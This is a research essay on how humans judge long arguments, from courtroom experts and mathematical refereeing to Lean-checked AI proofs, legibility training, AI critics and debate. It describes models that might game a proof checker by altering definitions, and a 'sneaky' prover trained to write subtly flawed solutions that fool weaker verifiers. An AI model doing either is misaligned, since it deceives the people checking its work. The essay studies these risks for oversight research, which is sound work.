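Some courts have experts testify together, a procedure called concurrent evidence. The experts can respond to each other directly instead of only answering lawyers' questions, and the trial judge can ask them exactly where they disagree. This procedure is closer to debate than ordinary testimony, and it could stop a misleading claim from going unanswered.

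### Do trial judges do better?

Trial judges have more education than most jurors and far more practice at weighing evidence. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, American federal judges have had to decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Court suggested that they consider whether the theory is falsifiable (whether some possible observation could show it is wrong), the method's error rate, whether other scientists have reviewed the research, and whether the field generally accepts it.

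*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed a random sample of state court judges across the United States. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers for expert testimony, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and only 4% clearly understood error rates.

Kovera and McAuliff tested whether judges can recognise a bad study, which a judge might do even without being able to explain falsifiability in an interview. They asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony in a sexual harassment case, and varied whether her study was sound, lacked a control group, contained a confound or allowed for experimenter bias. The quality of the study made no difference to the judges' decisions. In a later experiment, judges were also likely to admit the results of an intelligence test whether or not it was reliable.

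Training may help judges somewhat. In a survey summarised by CSAFE (2025), judges underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than lay people or lawyers did. Judges with more training in forensic evidence reported excluding more of it. This could mean that they recognise more bad evidence or that they are stricter with all evidence.

Legal training does not remove bias either. Hans describes a study in which law students and state judges rated research on the death penalty more highly when the results matched their own views. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) argues that trial judges overestimate their abilities and so sometimes fail to appoint independent experts when they need them.

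*Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) covers 714 American rulings on competition law from 1996 to 2006. Baye and Wright classed a case as economically complex if the ruling used any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "economist". At least one party appealed 50.5% of the complex rulings and 26.2% of the simple ones.

Appeal courts reversed 27.7% of the complex rulings that reached them, compared with 18.6% of the simple ones. That works out to about 14% of all complex rulings and 5% of all simple ones, including those never appealed. So complexity was associated with more mistakes, or at least with more disagreement from higher courts, but most complex rulings were not reversed.

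These are imperfect measures of error. Parties may appeal because a lot of money is at stake, and such cases are more likely to involve economists. They may also settle after a bad ruling instead of appealing. Once Baye and Wright controlled for the year, case type, plaintiff type and court, the difference in appeal rates shrank from 24 percentage points to about 11.

Some of the judges had taken a two-and-a-half-week course in basic economics. In simple cases, trained judges' decisions were appealed less often, by about 10 to 12 percentage points, though the difference was only weakly significant with controls. Baye and Wright found no detectable effect in complex cases. They conclude that basic economics training helps judges with simple cases but isn't enough for complex ones.

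That is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The estimate for complex cases is so imprecise that training could have reduced appeals in those cases by ten percentage points too, and the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. Experience with earlier competition cases had no significant effect either, but many of the judges had little or no such experience, so this is weak evidence about how well a specialist would do.

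## How do mathematicians check proofs too long to read?

Long mathematical proofs avoid several of the problems that make trials hard to learn from. The judges are experts, a proof is either valid or not, and the argument is usually fragile, since one false step can invalidate a proof of any length. Mathematicians had also been judging arguments of hundreds or thousands of pages for decades before AI systems began to write them.

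### How referees read

When a mathematician submits a paper to a journal, the editor asks one or more referees whether it is correct and important. Few referees check every line. They usually start with the overall plan and ask whether the main steps would together prove the theorem. Then they look hard at anything suspicious, such as a point where a difficult problem suddenly becomes easy. They generally trust published results.

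Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians for *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs*. They describe three strategies: reading line by line, breaking the proof into parts and seeing how they fit together, and relying on other mathematicians who have already read it. None of these is purely deductive. For instance, a reader who doubts a step may test it on a few examples instead of proving it.

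Checking suspicious steps can work much better than checking steps at random, but only if flaws tend to look suspicious. Suppose a referee notices 80% of the flaws in the steps they check, and can narrow a proof's only flaw down to 100 of its 1,000 steps. If they check 50 of those 100, they have a 40% chance of catching the flaw, compared with 4% if they check 50 steps picked at random from the whole proof.

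Referees also have to fill in steps the author left out. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, used AI models to extract proofs from 2,118 textbooks and look for substantive missing steps. They collected about 206,000 records of proofs and 174,000 of missing steps. These counts are rough because AI models decided what was missing, but a referee who rejected every proof with a gap would reject many textbook proofs.

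Experts don't always agree about which gaps matter. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and students. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more than the students did, apparently to work out why one line followed from another, but they still sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid.

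In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one short argument from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually didn't change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

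This disagreement is a problem for any procedure in which one side points to a flaw and the judge rules on it. The mathematicians seem to have had different standards for how much a proof may leave unsaid. Length and technicality can't explain why they disagreed, because any of them could follow the argument.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that the densest way to pack equal balls is the way grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, which he had completed with the help of a student, Samuel Ferguson. The proof had around 300 pages of text and a large body of computer code and data, which ruled out thousands of possible arrangements one at a time.

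The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify it. The editor told Hales that they never would, because they had run out of energy. The *Annals* published the text in 2005 anyway.

These referees stopped checking because they were tired rather than because they got stuck on a particular step. They had found no fatal flaw. A judge in the simple model would reject the proof for lack of certainty after enough mistaken objections, but the referees gave a probability that it was correct. That was sensible, though it isn't what mathematicians normally want from a referee.

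Hales was not satisfied with 99% and started a project to write the whole proof in a formal language, so that a proof checker could verify it. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. The project finished in 2014. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof took about 20 years of human work and is around 500,000 lines long.

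So the referees' verdict was right, though the original proof contained errors. Hales and his colleagues published a list of corrections in 2010, none of which overturned the result. Logically, one wrong step invalidates a proof, but mathematicians can often repair the step because they understand what it was meant to achieve.

Some repairs are large. In the early 1980s mathematicians announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof ran to thousands of pages in hundreds of papers by many people. One part was incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith didn't fill the gap until 2004, with more than a thousand new pages. The theorem held, but mathematicians had been using it for about twenty years before anyone had a full proof.

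### Refereeing AI proofs

AI systems have made these problems much more common. In an early test called First Proof, in February 2026, mathematicians posed research problems that they had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. OpenAI submitted attempts by one of its models. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially thought one of these attempts was probably correct, but changed its mind after criticism from experts and other readers.

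That audit covers a later and more ambitious set of proofs. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in areas ranging from geometry to quantum information. An internal model produced the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated the results into Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians. Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 human assessments of the written proofs, with at least one for each result.

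None of the assessments identified a confirmed error in a main result. But some reviewers checked much more than others. One recalculated a central constant and got the paper's value, but didn't rederive all the estimates. Three of the ten results had only one assessment each.

One of the two reviewers of the eighth result, a proof of an inequality known as Ehrhart's volume conjecture, recommended minor revisions. The other recommended major ones because the most technical passages were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this problem as "verification incomplete", which they distinguish from a confirmed error, a gap that nobody has filled, and a missing calculation that a reader could easily supply. A verdict limited to "right" or "wrong" would have left out this objection, which was the most useful part of the second reviewer's report.

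One reviewer wrongly reported a flaw in the sixth result. A condition in the paper involved the probability of failure, written as a symbol with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the symbol now meant the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, which had a counterexample. The reviewer withdrew the objection after looking at the original page.

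Later research provided further evidence for two of the results. One mathematician proved a stronger version of the seventh, and another independently found a counterexample to a conjecture that the fourth had refuted. Reaching the same conclusion by a second route can catch errors that a second reading of the same proof might miss.

Sienicki and Sienicki helped to organise and write the assessments, so their audit is not independent. The absence of confirmed errors also does not show how good the reviewers were at finding them, because even a careless reviewer would have found none if the proofs were sound. A better test would include some proofs with known flaws, as the experiments on AI-written reasoning did.

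AI models can also act as referees. To grade models' solutions to textbook exercises, Fang and colleagues had another model review each solution eight times against a reference answer, and accepted it only if none of the reviews found a substantive error. Suppose each review wrongly reports an error in 5% of sound proofs and finds a real one in half of all flawed proofs. If the reviews are independent, this rule catches 99.6% of flawed proofs but rejects about a third of sound ones. Eight reviews by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so in practice the rule probably catches fewer flawed proofs and rejects fewer sound ones.

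### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be the longest argument that anyone has had to judge so far. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It says that the zeta function, which encodes information about the prime numbers, equals zero only at certain well-understood points and on a single line. This limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can differ from its expected value.

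On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions. As Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Alpöge did not publish a paper, but 175,187 files of Lean code with about 17 million lines and no comments. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

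Alpöge said he had drafted the proof, but that the draft was unreadable and ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this number was a joke, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length was 60,000 pages. A referee who read ten pages an hour, which is very fast for research mathematics, would need about three years of full-time work to read it once.

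Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena. The post lists four questions to ask before believing a theorem because an AI system has proved it in Lean.

The first is whether the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Buzzard gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The Lean statement covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

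The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He refused to say anything about the proof until he could see it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

The other two questions are whether the code proves the intended statement and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Someone could change a definition deep inside millions of lines of code so that a theorem with the right name is trivial. Lean has also had a bug that could let it accept a false proof. Both are serious concerns with AI-written code, because a model rewarded for getting proofs past the checker may have learned to do so by any means.

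The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four questions within about a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had checked. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.

Volunteers ran the proof through several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, to rule out a bug. Two of these checkers have a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. Maier notes that a few of the slowest checks were still running the next morning, but no check had rejected the proof.

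Running a proof through several programs, written separately in different languages, is a very good way to recheck a long argument. Rereading helps little when both readers tend to miss the same flaws, and these programs are less likely to share a bug than two mathematicians are to share a blind spot. The method is also quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker got through the full proof in under 28 minutes.

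Length affects a program like this much less than it affects a person. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the same checker examined 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. A person who wrongly objected to only one in 10,000 would raise about 148 mistaken objections, while the checker raised none.

Much of the proof's length also turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. Sernau's group also released a "readable" edition meant for people. It has about 300,000 lines, about four times as many as the compact version, which shows that length can be a poor measure of difficulty.

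### Does the statement mean what people think?

With a proof checker, people no longer have to read the proof, but they still have to read the theorem's statement and every definition the statement relies on. This task is much shorter but highly technical, because the reader has to understand both the mathematics and the formal language.

Experts often make mistakes when they write theorem statements in a formal language. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent *Annals* papers in Lean, without their proofs. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had AI models check for mistakes. The models found some in 11 of the 50.

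That is a 22% error rate after careful human review, and most of the theorems were easy to state. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard it would be to write their main theorems in Lean, and 36 of the 50 they completed were in the easiest group. The rate may be higher for harder theorems. But the team fixed all 11 errors before publishing the collection, and nobody has found another mistake in it since.

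A larger collection, Formal Conjectures, had 3,604 statements in October 2026, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections to statements that didn't mean what they should. If each correction fixed a different statement, about 14% of the statements were wrong. The true share could be lower, because some statements may have needed several corrections, or higher, because others may contain mistakes that nobody has noticed.

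The AI audit also found seven *Annals* papers whose theorems were false as published because the authors had left out an assumption. One theorem gives an upper limit that includes the logarithm of a number. If that number is 1, its logarithm is zero and the limit fails. The authors and referees presumably assumed the number was at least 2.

Most of these slips are trivial, and no specialist would lose confidence in the papers because of them. Expert readers repair small errors, often without noticing, but Lean can't prove a false statement even when its author meant something sensible. A person who translates a theorem into Lean has to make every repair explicitly, and may choose the wrong one.

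The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes omits the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code omits the main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole paper.

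The written proof can also differ from the formal one, so a theorem can be true even if the explanation people read is wrong. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about a result that OpenAI announced on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Their paper shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it.

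The Riemann hypothesis was unusually well suited to a proof checker. Its statement is short, and it was in Mathlib before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. Maier explains that volunteers also checked the statement's meaning by combining the proof with earlier Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers already known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. If Mathlib's version had meant something else, the derivation would probably have failed.

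Other theorems are much harder to state. When Buzzard was writing, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem whose proof had a gap for twenty years. The theorem's formal statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI system. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of them.

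Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This makes sense, because the classification is a complete list of groups, and a mistake in one entry would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. But the same argument would be a bad one for a theorem that a mistake could make easier to prove. If someone accidentally defined a "dangerous" program so that no program qualified, a proof that a given program isn't dangerous would be short and worthless.

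### Is it enough to know that a proof is correct?

Mathematicians disagree about how much it matters that nobody understands the Riemann proof. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". By that standard, a formal proof is better than a refereed one. Someone who needs the Riemann hypothesis for their own theorem can now use it without reading any of the proof's 17 million lines.

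Others think a proof should explain why a theorem is true. Landymore reports that many mathematicians doubt the value of long AI-written proofs for this reason. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to hold up but said mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and would take years to extract the ideas.

Mathematicians have started to explain the proof. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages, but it reduced the central inequality to thirteen assumptions and proved none of them outright. Volunteers confirmed in a day that the proof was correct, but explaining it will evidently take much longer.

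Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, makes a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this belief basically an appeal to authority and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

By that standard, mathematicians know rather little. Very few have read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and anyone else who uses the result relies on them. Lean is a better authority than a small group of specialists in at least one way, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check without having to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic.

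For overseeing AI, whether an answer is right matters more than whether it is enlightening. But understanding also helps people notice when they have asked for the wrong thing. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but warn that formalising everything as fast as possible is likely to do "lasting damage". One obvious danger is that a flawed definition in a shared library could affect every theorem that uses it, and more checking of the proofs wouldn't reveal the flaw.

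Ordinary human reading is still useful, and AI systems can help with it. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of posting it, Vakil reported that readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models. This suggests that AI systems can quickly point people to the parts of a long proof that need attention, although Conrad may already have noticed the same problems.

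### Arguments that Lean can't check

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions and assumptions. That is nearly all that needs checking in mathematics, because mathematicians agree on the assumptions, but in most other subjects people disagree about the assumptions themselves. In the Roundup trials, for instance, logic could not settle whether results from rodents apply to people.

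Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about extending their audits to other sciences. A physics derivation can be flawless and still depend on an approximation that doesn't apply. Biology depends even more on whether a model fits the evidence. Kosmos was least accurate when it interpreted data and literature together, and nobody knows how to write that kind of step in Lean.

A formal proof can make an uncertain argument look stronger than it is. Lean could verify every step of a deduction from 100 independent factual premises, but if each premise is 99% likely to be true, there is only a 37% chance that they all are. Scientists usually rely on robust arguments instead, which a single chain of deductions represents poorly.

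Claims about AI are also harder to state correctly than theorems. Experts at first misstated about a fifth of the *Annals* theorems, even though mathematicians define their terms more carefully than almost anyone else. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of "this AI system is safe to deploy".

A proof checker can still check some parts of these arguments. A safety assessment might include a statistical bound, or a claim that a program never sends data outside a secure network. People could prove such claims formally if they could state them correctly, which would leave the judge more time for the premises that only evidence can support.

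## Can AI arguments be made easier for people to check?

Lean can't check most arguments, so people will have to keep reading them. Researchers have tried to make this easier by changing how the reasoning looks on the page, training models to write reasoning that a weaker reader can check, and having a second AI system point out likely mistakes.

Any of these methods could backfire. If a clearer layout leads people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, it has raised their trust in the AI without improving their ability to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. To measure that ability, an experiment has to include plenty of sound and flawed arguments.

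### Graphs and highlights

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested layouts on 125 students at two American universities. Each student judged ten AI-written solutions to school arithmetic problems, all in the same format, and tried to name the faulty step in any solution they rejected:

| Format | Verdicts correct | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
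|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph linking each quantity to the next | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Accuracy was higher with all three interactive formats than with plain text, but the differences among the three could be due to chance, as could the differences in time between any two formats. The interactive formats also shared several features that the plain text lacked, such as a summary of the problem's key numbers, so the graph may not have caused the improvement.

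Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than any group did. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore also have raised their scores. The results for locating the faulty step suggest that the new formats did help students find errors, because a student who guessed would pick the right step only about one time in five. But each student saw only one sound solution, too few to show whether the new formats caused more false rejections.

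The result also sits awkwardly with Lim and colleagues' six-format study, in which more structure didn't help.

The solutions had four to seven steps. Zhou and colleagues left out longer ones because they might have overburdened the participants. A graph with 700 steps wouldn't fit on a screen, so the benefit might disappear for long arguments, where judges need it most. The students could also have solved these problems themselves, so the experiment didn't test long or technical arguments.

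Zhou and colleagues based their colour coding on a method that Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues introduced in *HoT* (2025). The model marks the key facts in a question and then highlights where its answer uses them. With the highlights, people took about 47 seconds to check an answer instead of 62 and got better at recognising right answers, but they also accepted more wrong answers. A highlight shows that a number in the answer came from the question, which is reassuring, but the answer may still use the number wrongly.

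### Evidence without the verdict

People may do better if they see the AI's evidence and not its conclusion. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared how accurately people judged factual claims with different kinds of help:

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages found by a search | 79% | 54% |
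| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

The explanations mostly increased trust. They helped a lot when they were right, but when they were wrong, people did worse than chance. The search passages helped less on claims where the explanation was right, but did no harm where it was wrong.

On these figures, explanations produce better overall accuracy than search passages once ChatGPT is right more than about 70% of the time. This is a problem for oversight because, as models improve, anyone who looks only at overall accuracy will tend to choose explanations, the kind of help that makes people worst at catching the remaining mistakes.

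A later Google DeepMind paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. An AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) cites a finding that people who see a model's answers rely on them too much when the model is least confident, which is when human judgment would be most useful.

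These experiments concern facts that a person can look up. Hiding the verdict is much harder with a long argument, because the whole argument supports its conclusion.

### The prover-verifier game

Developers can train a model to write reasoning that is easier to check, instead of changing how the reasoning is displayed. The best-known attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study. It used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old, and school maths problems with known answers.

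In the game, a large model called the prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model called the verifier scores how likely each solution is to be right. The verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used to train the prover, and it stands in for a human reader who is less capable than the AI.

In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions until it tends to score the right ones higher. They then use those scores to train the prover, which is randomly told to be "helpful" or "sneaky". The prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be right when it is told to be helpful and wrong when it is told to be sneaky. The researchers add both kinds of solution to the mixture and train a new verifier on it, so a trick that worked in one round usually fails in the next.

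Kirchner and colleagues prove that, with idealised players, the game can settle only where the verifier accepts every solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution any prover could write. Real models only approximate this result.

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get right answers. Its solutions became longer, often solving the same problem in several ways, and eventually turned into near-gibberish that still ended in the right answer.

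For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the different provers, with 45 seconds for each, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less heavily optimised solutions. After several rounds of the game, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's.

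This gain was in discernment. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so accepting everything would have scored about 50%.

However, the helpful prover improved only half as much in maths as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

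The wrong solutions in the main test were unintended mistakes by the helpful prover. Deliberately misleading solutions seem to have become harder for people to spot as training went on. This was found in a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. But the solutions also changed in a way that fits this finding. Early sneaky solutions were full of obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the words of the problem. A solution with only one subtle flaw is the hardest kind to catch for a judge who can check only a sample of the steps.

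In the same experiment, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check any explanation. If so, training for legibility might stop working for people once AI systems are far enough ahead of them.

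### What came after

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss of accuracy by letting one model solve the problem however it likes and having another rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee tried this with small models on school maths. The solver got 57.0% of problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions had the right answer. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3% right. Using a separate rewriting model therefore avoided nearly all of the loss, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more easily.

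The original problem remains because developers now train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training only for correctness again produced the least legible reasoning. However, the legibility score fell only 2.1 points from a baseline above 90, and another AI model did the rating.

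Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a more demanding test. They gave small models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether the small models could reach the right answer from there. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, more accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first.

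Short reasoning wasn't especially useful to the small models. Several of the models whose reasoning helped most wrote thousands of words with a lot of repetition, while some of the most concise ones ranked in the bottom half. One likely reason is that concise reasoning skips steps that a strong reader can fill in and a weak one can't. Human judges may face the same trade-off, since shortening an argument can make each remaining step harder to follow. But people, unlike small models, get bored, so repetition may be much more of a problem for them.

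### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that reads an answer and lists its possible faults. Unlike an opposing debater, it doesn't have to defend a rival answer.

A good critic could save a judge a lot of checking. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. The critic marks 20 steps, and 70% of the time the flaw is among them. A judge who checks those 20 steps and notices 80% of the flaws they look at will catch the flaw 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% if they checked 20 steps at random. But if the critic also marks 20 steps in every sound argument, and each mistaken warning has a 5% chance of persuading the judge, the judge will reject 64% of sound arguments. The critic's value therefore depends heavily on whether judges can dismiss its mistaken warnings.

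OpenAI trained a critic of this kind for code, called CriticGPT (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had changed. They then rated critiques of those programs, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

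CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments. The edited critiques were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs, so the reviewers evidently recognised some of the false claims.

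This is only partial evidence that people can tell good code from bad with a critic's help. Every program in the main comparisons had a known bug, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a critic would persuade people to reject good code.

McAleese and colleagues also tested a simpler version of CriticGPT, without the search step that the full system uses to improve its critiques. They ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a serious fault. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem, and a bad objection may have persuaded some of those reviewers.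 Even so, the critic probably found real mistakes that people had missed.

The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread across many lines. A judge of a long argument would most like help with similar flaws, such as two distant steps that each look fine but contradict each other.

A critic can also distract people from problems it doesn't mention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones, and they didn't save any time.

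Newer critics still occasionally invent faults. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific papers, giving them only the text. One criticized a figure for lacking clear axis labels, although it had not been given the figure. Anyone with the paper could dismiss that objection in seconds, but an invented gap in a technical proof would take much longer, and a non-expert might never be able to dismiss it.

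### Splitting a proof into blocks

Another approach is to reorganise the argument so that a reader can check each part on its own. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite mathematical proofs as self-contained blocks. Each block states what it assumes, what it concludes and why, in ordinary mathematical language. The model then checked the blocks one at a time, assuming that the earlier results each block uses are correct. This does not guarantee that the proof is correct, as checking it in Lean would.

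This can expose errors. For example, an AI-written solution to an olympiad problem proved that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. Much later, it treated this result as proof that all the non-zero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set could contain 2 and −3. The two claims are far apart in the original text, but the rewritten block puts the earlier result right next to the step that misuses it.

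The checker in these experiments was always a model, not a person. The hardest test used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. With the blocks, the model found 66% of those errors (its recall), and the referees had also found 77% of the faults it reported (its precision). When the same model read each proof whole, its recall was 54% and its precision 76%. Finding more errors without a higher share of false alarms is an improvement in discernment, but the difference is only about three errors, and only three of the 16 proofs were sound.

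Barkallah and colleagues also tested longer and harder material, which few of the other studies did. On competition problems, a smaller model found around 90% of the errors with or without the blocks. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, the model did clearly better with the blocks, but it still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight attempts. The papers were longer and more technical than the competition solutions, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference made the blocks more useful.

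Blocks might help people for the same reason. On the competition problems, the amount of text the model needed for each check didn't grow with the length of the proof, so a human judge would have less to hold in mind at once. Stating every assumption could also expose missing premises, which people often overlook. But longer proofs have more blocks, so mistaken objections would still add up. The blocks are also about as technical as the original proof, so someone who doesn't know the mathematics wouldn't find them easier to judge.

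## Does hearing a second AI argue the other side help the judge?

Debate, unlike a critic alone, lets the system that gave the answer reply to objections. This might help the judge tell good objections from bad ones. It might also leave the judge doubting both sides equally, as mock jurors sometimes did after hearing opposing experts. At least five research teams tested debate with human judges between 2022 and 2026, and most found that it helped.

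### Arguing about short stories

The earliest of these results was negative. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people hard multiple-choice questions about short stories. The judges read human-written arguments for the right answer and a wrong one, then a counter-argument to each. They had five minutes per verdict and could look through the story, but not for long enough to read it carefully. The researchers hoped the second round would help, after an earlier experiment had found that a single argument for each answer didn't.

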